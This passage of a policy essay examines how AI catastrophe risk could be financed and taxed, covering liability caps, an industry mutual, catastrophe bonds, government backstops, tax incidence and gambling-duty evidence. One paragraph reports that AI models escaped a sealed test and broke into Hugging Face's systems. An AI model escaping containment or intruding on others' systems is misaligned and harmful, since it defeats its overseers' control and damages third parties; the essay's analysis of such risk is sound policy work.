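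The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for the government's response and for certain damages that the owner doesn't cover. Its main source of money was a tax of 9 cents on each barrel of domestic crude oil and imported petroleum products. The IRS confirmed that the tax expired on December 31, 2025, and The Tax Adviser still described it as expired in June 2026. Congress also let it lapse in 1994 and 2018 and later revived it both times.

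The fund can operate for a while without the tax. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) reports a balance of $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal year 2024, up from $485 million in 2006.

Like the Superfund taxes, this tax never rewarded care. Owners have an incentive to be careful because they can lose their liability limit if they are reckless. Any cap on AI providers' liability should have the same exception for recklessness.

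### Are liability caps subsidies?

Critics call a cap a subsidy because someone else bears the cost above it. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that does $200 billion of damage. The expected cost is $2 million a year, of which the industry and its insurers bear only about $163,000. Victims or taxpayers bear the other $1.8 million, which is more than the average site's premium. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the subsidy would be only about $18,000 a year, so its size depends on a probability that is very hard to measure.

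Defenders of the Price-Anderson Act reply that no reactor owner could pay $200 billion. An owner with $10 billion in assets would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion, whereas the Act can collect $16.3 billion, mostly from companies not involved in the accident. Governments also find it nearly impossible to refuse help after a disaster. Trout and colleagues argue that governments should therefore promise the help in advance and demand premiums or security measures in return. They say the Price-Anderson system has made the government a modest profit. They call the federal backstop for terrorism insurance, created in 2002, a straight subsidy, and it has probably encouraged moral hazard.

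The defence works only when the cap is higher than what the company could pay by itself. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, so a cap of $16.3 billion could excuse it from damages it could afford. Congress also needed the cap to attract investors to nuclear power, but AI companies have raised enormous sums without one. A better arrangement would leave the provider that caused the disaster fully liable and cap only what its competitors must contribute.

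Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which AI companies would share the damages that a bankrupt competitor could not pay. Each company would then have a reason to watch the others. The companies might also set up a joint insurer to protect themselves, as many of the largest American law firms have done.

### A mutual insurer for AI companies

A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire mutual in Philadelphia in 1752. Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit it with encouraging people to build in brick, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*.

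*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, a Lawfare article by Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist (2026), proposes a mutual insurer for the companies that build the most advanced models. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pay for shared research. All three authors work for AIUC, which might benefit if the idea caught on.

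Members of a mutual pay premiums before a disaster. Afterwards, the mutual pays victims from its reserves. If those run out, it can ask members for more money if its rules allow. CSIS says an earlier version of the plan, in Trout and colleagues' report, involved about $500 million of private insurance, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

Only a few leading AI companies could share a loss, whereas Philadelphia had thousands of houses. If 95 equal members had to raise $20 billion, each would pay about $211 million. Five members would pay $4 billion each, and if the one responsible went bankrupt, the other four would pay $5 billion each. They would also have to pay at a time when customers and investors might be abandoning AI, and OpenAI is already making large losses. Collecting much of the money in advance would be safer. If five members each paid in $1 billion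 a year, the pool would reach $20 billion in four years.

Members of a small mutual can police each other more easily. A company that pays a fifth of a rival's damages has far more reason to inspect that rival than a reactor owner that pays 1% of another owner's damages. But each member pays only a fifth of its own damages, which weakens its reason to add safeguards, as in a compensation fund with equal shares. The mutual would have to charge more to members that leave out safeguards, or threaten to expel them.

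Five competitors might not inspect one another fairly, because four of them could use an inspection to slow down the fifth. Outside inspectors would help. So would a law requiring companies to join the mutual or carry equivalent insurance, because otherwise a company could leave as soon as the mutual criticised it.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors can also cover losses from a disaster. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil proposed a version for AI in AI Frontiers in January 2026. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would keep it in safe assets, and AI developers would pay them a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe happened, the entity would release some or all of the money for payouts, and the investors would lose the amount released.

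Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average. They would want that back plus four to six times as much again for taking an unfamiliar risk, so the yearly return would be

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover, at an annual cost of 10 to 14 percent of the cover. The developers would be paying five to seven times the expected loss, but the money would already be available when a disaster happened, and nobody would have to collect it from struggling competitors.

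Half a billion dollars would cover only 2.5% of a $20 billion disaster, and is a third of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators required the bonds and investors came to trust them. Trout and colleagues are less hopeful, and note that such bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market. Investors would also worry that an AI disaster would lower the value of their shares at the same time.

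Reti and Weil would reward care by charging each developer according to an independent index of its safety practices. The incentive would be weak at first. If a developer's share of the cover was $100 million and a better score reduced its rate from 14% to 10%, it would save $4 million a year, which would not pay for a $100 million safeguard. Even with $1 billion of cover, it would save only $40 million a year.

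Another problem is defining the catastrophe that triggers payment. If the bonds paid only after a court ruling, victims could wait for years. A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources, would be quicker to confirm but might not match the harm. Payment could instead depend on the whole industry's losses, which would avoid arguments over whose model was responsible, but with only five developers in the pool, one careless company could use up everyone's cover. Separate bonds for each developer would prevent this, though each would be smaller.

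Reti and Weil say that if nobody bought the bonds, this would be a warning that the risk was higher than developers assumed. But investors could also stay away because they didn't understand the bonds.

### Government as insurer of last resort

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover disasters that private insurers can't. In return, developers would have to pay the government a fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing power. If a run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, for example, the fee would be $10 million. Trout contrasts this with nuclear indemnity fees, which depended on a plant's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to be more careful once they had built the plant.

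A government agency would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster, and a survey of experts would supply the probability. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks experts for their own answer and for a prediction of what others will say. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of the experts say "1 in 10,000" when the group had predicted 20%. The answer scores

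ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41,

while one that 10% gave and the group had predicted at 20% scores −0.69. People who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than others do, so each expert should expect an honest answer to score well.

Developers would take part in the survey too, because they know things about their models that outsiders don't. But they would also want a low fee, and with only a few of them, they could easily agree on a low estimate. Trout would therefore have independent experts greatly outnumber them, fine collusion heavily, and possibly ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

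These precautions seem sensible, but a fee based on the survey could still fail to reward careful developers. Trout's sample question has experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the fee used only that answer, a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one that used the same amount of computing power. To distinguish between them, the experts would have to judge each developer's safeguards separately, and many experts would know little about those safeguards.

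Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, and the government would add money to projects that several developers supported. Under the formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers gave $1 million each, the project would get $25 million, of which the government would pay $20 million. If one developer gave $5 million, the government would add nothing. The formula would suit research that helps the whole industry, but money spent on research could not go to victims. After a large disaster, taxpayers would probably pay most of the cost.

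Later proposals would make the industry pay more before taxpayers do. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers). CSIS recommends a similar structure but says Congress should wait for better data on AI incidents before setting the amounts. That delay is reasonable for the federal share, but Congress could start collecting the industry's share sooner.

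A backstop also needs a clear trigger. A meltdown is easy to trace to one reactor, but a faulty model could cause thousands of losses in different places, and each company might blame its own software or staff. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to a 2017 cyberattack. They settled the dispute, worth about $1.4 billion, in January 2024. CSIS wants the law to specify beforehand what kind of failure counts, how large the losses must be and which official decides.

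### Disasters that few people survive

No payment scheme can compensate most victims of a disaster that few people survive, and the survivors might not have the courts, banks or working government needed to pay them. Trout acknowledges that neither companies nor governments can pay for such a disaster. For losses this large, a charge is useful only if it makes the disaster less likely, so providers have to pay it beforehand.

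One way to deal with losses too large for a company or its insurer to pay is to charge for near misses. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS says that none of that summer's break-ins did substantial harm, so ordinary damages would probably be small. Weil argues that courts should add punitive damages for the disaster that might have happened. If an escape like this had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the punitive damages would be $10 million.

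Trout objects that judges and juries would be guessing the probability, that the awards might be unconstitutional, and that companies might spend more on lawyers than on safety. These are serious problems, but an award for a real escape would at least depend on what a company had done, not just on what experts thought of it.

An advance fee is hard to set when the possible loss is the death of everyone. At $10 million per death, the figure used earlier for suicides, eight billion deaths would come to $80,000 trillion. The fee for a training run with a one in a million chance of causing them would be $80 billion, about three-quarters of what Anthropic and OpenAI together earn in a year at their third-quarter pace. At one in a billion, the fee would be $80 million. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart, yet the higher fee would stop the run while the lower one would hardly matter. It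 would be more honest for a government to decide directly which tests a model must pass and when a company must stop training it.

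## Who bears the cost once prices adjust

The AI provider first pays the levy, insurance premium or fund contribution. It may then raise its prices, pay its suppliers or staff less, or leave its investors with a smaller profit. Economists call the final division of the cost its incidence, and a legislature has only limited control over it.

### A charge on a $20 subscription

Suppose many providers compete to sell AI subscriptions at $20 a month, and the government charges them $1 for each one. The effect on the price depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react to prices. The elasticity of demand, *D*, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply, *S*, is the percentage by which providers expand their sales when they receive 1% more for each. For a small charge,

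buyers' share = *S*/(*S* + *D*).

If *S* is 3 and *D* is 1, buyers bear three-quarters of the charge. The price rises to $20.75, and providers keep $19.75 after paying the government. The price is 3.75% higher, so buyers buy 3.75% fewer subscriptions. Providers receive 1.25% less for each one, so they offer 3 × 1.25%, or 3.75%, fewer, which matches the fall in demand.

Suppose the government collects the $1 from subscribers instead. Providers would have to cut the listed price to $19.75 to sell the same number of subscriptions. Subscribers would pay $19.75 to the provider and $1 to the government, the same total of $20.75. In a competitive market, the burden is split the same way whichever side hands over the money. This may not hold when one side can evade the charge more easily, as economists have found with American diesel taxes.

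Britain plans to charge electric car owners directly, whereas a levy on AI providers would charge the seller. From April 2028 owners of battery electric cars will owe 3p a mile, or about £255 a year for an average driver. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, expects this to put some people off buying electric cars. But manufacturers must meet rising targets for the share of electric cars they sell. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) concludes that they would have to lower their prices or sell fewer other cars. Manufacturers would therefore bear part of the cost, even though car owners pay the charge.

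For AI, the supply elasticity depends largely on computing power. The elasticities below are illustrative.

| Situation | *S* | *D* | Buyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers have no spare computing power | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Providers can expand slowly | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Providers can expand easily | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Providers can expand easily, but customers have good alternatives | 3 | 3 | 50% |
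| Providers can expand without limit at the same cost | Unlimited | 1 | 100% |

If every data centre is full, providers can't supply more at any price, and customers are already paying as much as they are willing to. A new charge would then come out of the providers' revenue. Over several years, though, providers could respond by building fewer data centres, and the smaller supply would push prices up. A levy introduced during a chip shortage could therefore fall on providers at first and gradually shift to users.

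### A provider that can set its own price

Only a few companies sell the most capable models, so perfect competition is a doubtful assumption. Take the opposite extreme, a single provider. At a monthly price of *p* dollars it sells 36 − *p* million subscriptions, and each one costs $4 to supply. Its monthly profit in millions of dollars is

(*p* − 4) × (36 − *p*),

which is highest at (36 + 4)/2, or $20. A charge of $2 per subscription raises the provider's cost to $6 and its best price to (36 + 6)/2, or $21. The provider passes on half the charge, and would do so for any charge of this kind as long as demand is a straight line and each subscription costs the same to supply.

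Other charges that raise a similar amount of money have quite different effects on the price.

| Monthly charge | Price | Subscribers | Money raised | Provider's profit after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20.00 | 16.0 million | Nothing | $256 million |
| 12.5% of profit | $20.00 | 16.0 million | $32 million | $224 million |
| 10% of revenue | $20.22 | 15.8 million | $32 million | $224 million |
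| $2 per subscription | $21.00 | 15.0 million | $30 million | $225 million |

With the profit tax, the provider keeps 87.5% of its profit. The price that maximizes profit before tax also maximizes it after tax, so the provider has no reason to change its price. A levy on revenue does raise the price, because the provider keeps only 90 cents of each dollar it takes in but still pays the full cost of computing. It needs $4.44 from a subscription to cover a cost of $4, so it acts as if that cost had risen by 44 cents and passes on half of the increase to subscribers.

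Users bear more of a revenue levy when each subscription costs more to supply. If that cost were $12 instead of $4, and demand still led the provider to charge $20 before the levy, a 10% levy would add 67 cents to the price. If the cost were $20 and competition had already pushed the price down to that level, the levy would raise the price to $22.22. Every answer from an AI model uses computing power, so AI providers would probably pass on more of a levy than a software company that can serve another customer at almost no cost.

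The figure of one half depends on the shape of demand. Suppose instead that a 1% price rise always loses the provider 2% of its sales. A provider with costs of $10 would then set its price at $20, and a $1 charge would lead it to raise that price by $2. Nobody outside the companies knows which shape better fits AI, so any precise forecast of pass-through would be a guess.

A government that wants steady income will prefer a levy on revenue to one on profit, but providers can more easily pass a revenue levy on to users. Owners would bear a tax on pure profit, at least at first.

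Owners can bear a smaller share of a profit tax over time, because actual profit taxes also fall on the return that persuades people to invest. Two increases in the tax on British landlords' rental income start in April 2027. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) warns that some landlords may leave and fewer new ones may enter, so that those who remain can charge higher rents. Similarly, if investors expected a profit tax to make data centres a poor investment, they would build fewer, and AI prices would eventually rise.

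### Britain's online casinos since April 2026

Britain raised its duty on online casino games from 21% to 40% of yield in April 2026, and the size of that increase makes it the most useful recent test of who bears the cost. About 150 companies offer such games to UK customers, according to HMRC's policy paper *Gambling duty changes* (2025).

The OBR estimated beforehand that operators would try to pass on about 90% of the increases in gambling duties by raising prices or paying out less. If behaviour didn't change, the whole package, including the later rise for online betting, would raise £1.8 billion in 2029–30. The OBR expected weaker demand to reduce that by £0.5 billion, partly because some customers would turn to unlicensed sites. It expected operators changing their products to reduce tax to cut another £0.1 billion, leaving £1.1 billion after rounding.

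A casino's price is the share of each stake that it keeps. Suppose it keeps 4p of every £1. At the old rate it paid 0.84p in duty and had 3.16p left. To have 3.16p left at the new rate, it must keep

3.16p/(1 − 0.40) = 5.27p.

A player who stakes £10,000 over a year would then lose £527 on average instead of £400. The casino could do this without raising any visible price. It could set its slot machines to return 94.7% of stakes instead of 96%, a change few players would notice in an evening.

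According to Tupikova, the first receipts from online gaming duty were £590 million in July, 108% more than a year earlier. The rate increase from 21% to 40% would by itself have raised receipts by 90%, so taxable yield must have been about 9% higher than a year before.

The regulator's figures are higher still. Online casinos' yield was £1.61 billion between April and June 2026 (Evans, 2026, *UK gambling yield reaches £4.7 billion as betting premises numbers fall*), about 15% more than the £1.4 billion of a year earlier (Focus Gaming News, *New data shows 7.3 per cent rise in British gambling yield*). The growth in taxable yield may look slower because the duty counts some free bets at face value and companies' accounting periods differ.

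Neither figure shows that the higher duty had no effect. *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that online casinos' yield had already grown by 14.8% in the year to March. Growth of 15% continues that trend, but growth might have sped up or slowed down without the higher duty, and the football World Cup, which began in June, may have brought extra customers to gambling sites.

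Yield also does not show who bears the cost, because it combines the amount that people stake with the share that casinos keep. If casinos had left their payouts unchanged, 15% growth in yield would mean that customers staked 15% more and the companies were paying the whole increase in duty. If every casino had instead protected its margin by keeping 5.27p rather than 4p, yield on the same stakes would have risen by 32%. Growth of only 15% would then mean that customers staked about 13% less and the remaining customers were paying for the increase in duty.

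The OBR concluded in October that gambling activity was falling more slowly than it had expected. It now forecasts that all betting and gaming duties will raise 31% more in 2026–27 than the year before. Online gaming duty made up half of all gambling tax receipts between April and July, according to *UK Remote Gaming Duty Now Half Of All Gambling Tax Receipts* (2026). Its share was 35% in roughly the same months of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Online Gaming Spurs Rise in UK Betting and Gaming Duties* (2025). The duty is clearly good at raising money, but working out who pays it would require separate figures for stakes and payouts on the same games before and after April, covering more than one quarter. HMRC says it will consider evaluating the effect on revenue once it has two years of data.

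### Squeezing the suppliers

Casinos can also pass the duty back to the companies that supply their games and software. iGB's *How the UK's gambling tax hike is hurting B2B suppliers* (2026) describes operators reconsidering their supplier deals. Mason (2026), in *Britain's 40% Gaming Duty Is Shifting Online Gambling's Margin*, argues that profit is instead moving from operators to suppliers. iGB is probably more reliable because it is a specialist trade publication, but both accounts could be right at different times.

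If a supplier receives 10% of a casino's yield before duty, it gets £10 on yield of £100. At the old rate, the casino had £79 left after duty, so the supplier's £10 was about 13% of that. At the new rate the casino has £60 left, and the £10 is about 17%. When the contract comes up for renewal, the casino will probably ask to base the supplier's share on yield after duty instead, which at 10% would reduce the payment to £6.

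An AI provider's most important suppliers sell it chips and computing power. Whether they would accept lower prices depends on the same formula, with the provider now as the buyer. If chip production can't change quickly and a levy reduces AI companies' demand for chips, chip prices would fall and Nvidia would bear some of the cost. That could suit a government, since Nvidia has the secure profits that AI providers lack. But a levy in one country would barely affect worldwide demand for chips, and Nvidia has no need to give discounts while other customers are waiting. Existing contracts also constrain providers. Anthropic's $895.4 billion of spending commitments will limit its ability to renegotiate.

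### Advertisements, marketplaces and vaccines

Taxes on digital services resemble an AI revenue levy more closely than gambling duty does. Britain's tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media sites and online marketplaces earn from British users. In 2020 Google responded by adding 2% to advertisers' bills for ads shown in Britain and 5% for ads shown in Austria, where the tax rate was 5%. Amazon raised the fees it charged independent sellers on its British site by 2%. A £15 fee on a £100 sale would rise to £15.30.

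The surcharges show that large technology companies will try to pass on a revenue levy and can do so within months, but they are weaker evidence about who finally paid. Google sells much of its advertising by auction. An advertiser who thinks a click is worth £1 can bid 98p once the surcharge applies and still pay about £1 in total. If all advertisers did this, Google would bear the tax even though it billed them for the surcharge. Amazon's sellers had less room to respond, because Amazon set their fees. The tax also did not cover goods that Amazon sold on its own account, so the surcharge fell on businesses that competed with Amazon's own shop. An AI provider could similarly raise the price deployers pay for access to its model while holding down the price of its own app.

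Liability costs can reach customers too. In *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (1994), the economist Richard Manning attributed most of the steep rise in the price of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough to the cost of litigation. Those lawsuits led Congress to set up the vaccine injury fund. Parents and public health programmes had almost no substitute for the vaccine, so demand hardly fell when the price rose. The formula predicts that buyers in such a market will bear nearly all of the cost. Manufacturers also left the market, which may have weakened competition.

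AI customers have more choice than those parents had. A shop can change providers, use a free model or do the work by hand, so if only one provider is charged, it should pass less of the charge on to customers. If every provider is charged, customers have fewer alternatives, and each provider can raise its price with less risk of losing them to the others.

### Cover that customers want

A charge that pays for something customers value will reduce use less than a tax of the same size. *Some Simple Economics of Mandated Benefits* (Lawrence Summers, 1989) makes this argument about jobs. Suppose the law makes employers provide health insurance that costs $2,000 a year per worker. If workers value the insurance at $2,000, they will accept $2,000 less in wages, and employers will have no reason to cut jobs. If the government instead taxed employers $2,000 per worker and insured everyone, employed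 or not, workers would have less reason to accept lower wages.

The same reasoning applies to customers. Suppose competition keeps the price of the AI tool for shops at its cost of $320 a year, and each $10 increase drives away 2% of customers. A $20 tax would raise the price to $340 and drive away 4%. Now suppose the law instead requires the provider to include insurance against lost data, which also costs $20 but is worth $15 to each shop. The price still rises to $340, but the tool is worth $15 more, so shops react as if the price had risen by $5, and only 1% leave. In general, if cover costs *c* and customers value it at *v*, they behave as if the price had risen by *c* − *v*.

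A law may be needed even when customers value cover at more than it costs, because they sometimes don't know the risk. Summers also points to adverse selection, where the people most likely to claim are the most eager to buy, so the price rises until careful customers drop out. A rule that includes everyone prevents this, but shops with good backups then subsidise those without, as in the earlier example.

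Compulsory insurance for third parties, by contrast, discourages use almost as much as a tax would. A shop gains nothing when the provider's insurer pays the owner of a wrecked server, unless the shop would otherwise have been sued, so its *v* is close to zero. Discouraging use is desirable here because the shop would otherwise ignore harm to outsiders.

Workers at AI companies could also bear part of the cost. The OBR assumes that employers will try to pass 76% of a rise in their payroll charges on to staff. But in a Bank of England survey a year after the government announced such a rise, 63% of firms named lower profit margins as their main response. AI researchers are scarce and can move between companies, so they are unlikely to accept lower pay because of a levy on revenue, though less sought-after staff are less able to refuse it.

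### Free users, contracts and investors

The provider of a free chatbot can pass on its costs without starting to charge users. It could show more advertisements, lower the limit on messages or switch free users to a cheaper model. These changes are hidden price rises, because users get a worse service while still paying nothing.

In the earlier scenario, where ChatGPT caused 1% of the suicides considered, the yearly charge was 30 cents per weekly user. If one user in 20 had a paid subscription and the provider recovered everything from subscribers, each would pay an extra $6 a year. But the charge would give the provider little reason to do this. A free user who brings in 20 cents a year from advertising and future subscriptions would become a loss, while a subscriber would cost only 30 cents more than before. The provider would be more likely to cut back the free service. That would reduce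 harm if free users were the ones in danger, but it would also shut out people who could not afford a subscription and were using the chatbot safely.

A levy on revenue does the reverse, because it adds no charge for free users but collects from a law firm with a thousand subscriptions. If the levy funded crisis services, business customers would be subsidising free users.

Business contracts delay pass-through. A provider that has promised a deployer a fixed price for two years must absorb a new levy until the contract ends, unless a clause lets it add taxes to the bill. After that, who bears the levy depends on bargaining power. A bank that spends $50 million a year on AI can threaten to move to another provider, whereas a small firm on standard terms will generally pay the new list price. Small customers might therefore bear a larger share than big ones, even though the levy rate is the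 same for everybody.

Investors bear whatever providers cannot pass on. Most of the loss comes when they first expect the charge, not when the company pays it. Suppose a tax on profit will cost a company $1 a share each year indefinitely, and investors want a return of 10%. The share should fall by $1/0.10, or $10, as soon as they believe the tax is coming. Anyone who buys the share later pays $10 less for it, and so is no worse off. The OBR similarly assumes that the cost of Britain's planned yearly surcharge on homes worth more than £2 million will feed fully into sale prices over time. A government that taxes AI companies years after the harm may be charging whoever owned the shares when it announced the tax, while early investors who had already sold would escape.

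### When passing on the cost is the purpose

Faivre and Cen distinguish a tax that corrects harmful behaviour from one that redistributes AI's costs and gains. When providers pass the tax on to customers through higher prices, this helps with correction but works against redistribution.

In the earlier example, strict liability added $20 to the price of the shop's agent, and a shop that valued it at less than the new price stopped buying it. If the provider had absorbed the $20 instead, that shop would have kept using the agent even though its use did more harm than good. A corrective charge is meant partly to make users consider the harm, so the objection that "users will end up paying" misses its purpose.

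The objection is much stronger against a levy meant to move money from AI companies to people who lose out. Representative Casar's bill would charge 3% of AI revenue while unemployment is low, to fund job creation. If competition forced providers to pass on the full charge, a $240 annual subscription would rise to $247.42. A translator who had lost work to AI and subscribed to keep up would help pay for the job programme. The rich would pay more in total if they used more AI, but not necessarily a larger share of their income.

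Senator Sanders's tax in company shares would be harder to pass on to users. Issuing new shares does not make another subscription more expensive to supply, so the provider's most profitable price stays the same and existing shareholders would bear the tax. But they might then expect a second such tax and invest less, in which case users would eventually face higher prices or poorer models.

Passing a corrective charge on to customers does little good when they can't easily cut back. An addicted gambler may stake just as much at worse odds and lose more money. Someone who has become dependent on a companion chatbot might pay a higher subscription and talk to it as much as before. The Treasury also wanted the higher duty to discourage companies from steering customers towards slots. It would do so by reducing their margins, so it works best if companies cannot recover the duty from their customers.

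Charges that differ between companies are harder to pass on than charges that everyone pays. In the insurance example, the check and the premium together cost provider A $45 per shop, while provider B paid $125 for its premium alone. If each has other costs of $300 per shop, A breaks even at a price of $345 and B at $425. If A can serve all the shops that want the tool, competition will hold the price near $345, and B will lose about $80 on every sale until it adds the check. B's owners will bear that loss, while users will still pay the $45 that safe operation costs.

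## How providers and users could escape the charge

Instead of adding the check or bearing the loss, Provider B's owners could escape the charge. Avoidance is lawful, such as moving the company abroad, while evasion is illegal, such as hiding sales. Customers can do both too, and British gamblers and bookmakers have done so for decades.

### How British betting went offshore

Until 2001 bookmakers in Britain owed a duty of 6.75% on every stake placed away from a racecourse. They also paid a levy to horse racing, and usually recovered both by charging customers 9%. *A Policy Response to the E-Commerce Revolution* (Paton, Siegel and Vaughan Williams, 2002) describes how, in May 1999, the bookmaker Victor Chandler announced a move to Gibraltar, where British duty did not apply. Chandler charged customers only 3%, so someone who staked £1,000 by telephone saved £60. Ladbrokes soon offered the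 same 3% from Gibraltar, as The Independent reported, and some internet bookmakers charged nothing.

The government first tried to keep customers from hearing about these offers. Marketing Week's *Offshore betting rule may sink UK gaming* reports that the Court of Appeal ruled it illegal to advertise offshore betting in Britain, which stopped Chandler from using services such as Teletext. But gamblers who already had the telephone number could still call. According to the National Audit Office's *Gambling Duties* (2005), Customs predicted that Britain would lose between a third and a half of its betting market to offshore companies if nothing changed.

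In October 2001 the government replaced the duty on stakes with a 15% duty on gross profits, also called gross gambling yield. The table compares the two duties on £100 of bets.

| Bookmaker's yield | Old duty | Old duty as a share of yield | New duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| £23 | £6.75 | 29% | £3.45 |
| £8 | £6.75 | 84% | £1.20 |
| £5 | £6.75 | 135% | £0.75 |

Paton and colleagues estimated the industry's average yield at about 23% of stakes, but internet and telephone bookmakers had much thinner margins. The old duty could take most of their yield or even exceed it, whereas the new one fell when competition reduced their margins.

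The largest bookmakers had agreed to bring their offshore business home in return. They moved so quickly that the government started the new duty three months early, according to HM Treasury's *Betting Tax to be Scrapped Early* (2001). Some smaller companies stayed abroad. Stakes rose from £7.1 billion in 2000–01 to £32.2 billion in 2003–04, though much of the increase came from new betting machines in shops, which customers played repeatedly. Paton, Siegel and Vaughan Williams (2004), in *Taxation and the Demand for Gambling*, also found that demand was highly sensitive to the tax rate.

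Revenue from the duty fell from £487 million to £383 million over the same years, but it could have fallen further under the old duty. If a third of the market had left and revenue had fallen in proportion, the old duty would have raised about £325 million, and if half had left, about £244 million.

### Taxing where the customer is

A low rate keeps companies in a country only until somewhere else offers a lower one. In 2009 William Hill and Ladbrokes moved online betting operations back to Gibraltar. In July 2011 HM Treasury announced a review that led Britain to start taxing online gambling by the customer's location in 2014. Suppose a casino in Gibraltar has a yield of £30 million from British customers and £10 million from German ones. Under the old rule it would have owed Britain nothing. Now it would owe 40% of the £30 million, or £12 million, and would owe the same if it moved to Malta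 or to Britain.

In 2002 Paton and colleagues warned that such a tax might conflict with European law, and that new internet companies might not register and would then undercut those that did. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a legal challenge from Gibraltar's gambling industry in 2017. Parliament tried to prevent the second problem in 2014 by requiring every company that serves British gamblers to hold a British licence. The threat of losing that licence deters large bookmakers from evading duty, but not websites that never had one.

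An AI levy could likewise be charged according to where the customer is. Moving OpenAI's headquarters to Dubai would not reduce a levy on its sales in Britain. Faivre and Cen note that companies can shift data centres, training and reported profits to places with lower taxes, but consumption is harder to move. Business customers could avoid the levy more easily. A bank with 5,000 staff in London could buy their AI subscriptions through its Dublin office, so the levy would need to depend on where people use the model rather than on who receives the invoice. Providers can often tell this from login records, although some users disguise their location.

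### Unlicensed gambling since April 2026

When Britain raised its duty on online casino games to 40% in April 2026, the industry warned that customers would leave for unlicensed sites. Most of the figures behind this warning come from the industry itself.

H2 Gambling Capital, a firm that sells data on gambling, estimates that offshore sites' yield from British customers grew from about £200 million in 2019 to £685 million in 2025. Evans (2026), in *Growth in UK offshore online market linked to tax hike, report finds*, explains that H2 starts from web traffic, adjusts it for time spent on each site, and then applies a "spend coefficient" because it believes offshore sites attract bigger spenders. Halving that coefficient would halve the estimate. The Betting and Gaming Council, the trade body for licensed companies, hosts the study on its website. H2's figures roughly double between 2023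 and 2025, before the duty rose, so something else must have caused that growth.

H2 Gambling Capital's *H2 Analysis of UK Online Tax Increase* (2025) predicted that licensed companies' share of online gambling would fall to 84%, and that the government would gain about £800 million instead of £1.6 billion. The official forecast was only somewhat more optimistic, with changes in behaviour reducing the potential gain by between a third and two-fifths.

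In August the Betting and Gaming Council warned that unlicensed bookmakers could take £1 billion in Premier League bets each season. Tupikova (2026) calls this figure arguable in *The BGC Puts £1bn on the Black Market*. The figure is the total staked, rather than the amount bookmakers keep after paying winnings. If they kept 10% of the stakes, the duty lost at 15% would be £15 million a season. The duty increase in April cannot explain these bets, because the duty on online sports betting does not rise until April 2027.

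In *UKGC Study* (2026), the Gambling Commission used bank data to find people who had repeatedly paid illegal gambling sites. Of these, 91% also used licensed companies, and 45% scored high enough to count as problem gamblers. Unlicensed sites therefore seem to attract many of the people the higher duty should protect. The study does not show that the duty drove them there, as some may have been looking for sites that ignore limits on their spending.

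The 15% growth in licensed online casinos' yield makes a mass departure unlikely. But none of these figures compares the unlicensed market just before and after April 2026, so the duty's effect on that market remains unknown.

HM Treasury considered the illegal market small in November 2025, but still promised £26 million more for enforcement. The Gambling Commission now targets illegal operators' payments and assets as well as their websites. It has referred more than £40 million in suspected criminal funds for freezing since January, according to *Gambling Commission Targets Illegal Operators' Funds* (2026). Blocking payments makes sense because a new website costs almost nothing to set up, while a new bank account is harder to get. It works less well when customers pay in cryptocurrency.

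A small levy would give AI users little reason to look for an untaxed seller. A levy of 1.1% on a $20 monthly subscription comes to 22 cents, and few people would trust their documents to an unknown company to save that. At 40%, they would save $8 a month and might reconsider.

### Changing what counts as AI revenue

Providers can also stay where they are and report less of whatever the government taxes. Revenue, for example, depends on how a company counts it. The press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion, but Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the company's own method gives $50 billion. OpenAI had not lost any customers. The larger figure counted certain sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, so that investors could compare the two companies.

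Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, which keeps $20. Anthropic's method records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while OpenAI's records $80 of revenue. Both follow American accounting rules, under which the right method depends on who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. A 1.1% levy on revenue would be $1.10 under Anthropic's method and 88 cents under OpenAI's. On OpenAI's total revenue, it would be $770 million or $550 million, depending on the method.

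A levy would give both companies a reason to prefer the smaller figure, although neither chose its method to escape one. A provider might rewrite its contracts to make the cloud company the official seller. The simplest remedy is to base the levy on the full price the final customer pays, whoever sends the bill. OpenAI gave investors a figure on roughly this basis, so it presumably has most of the necessary records.

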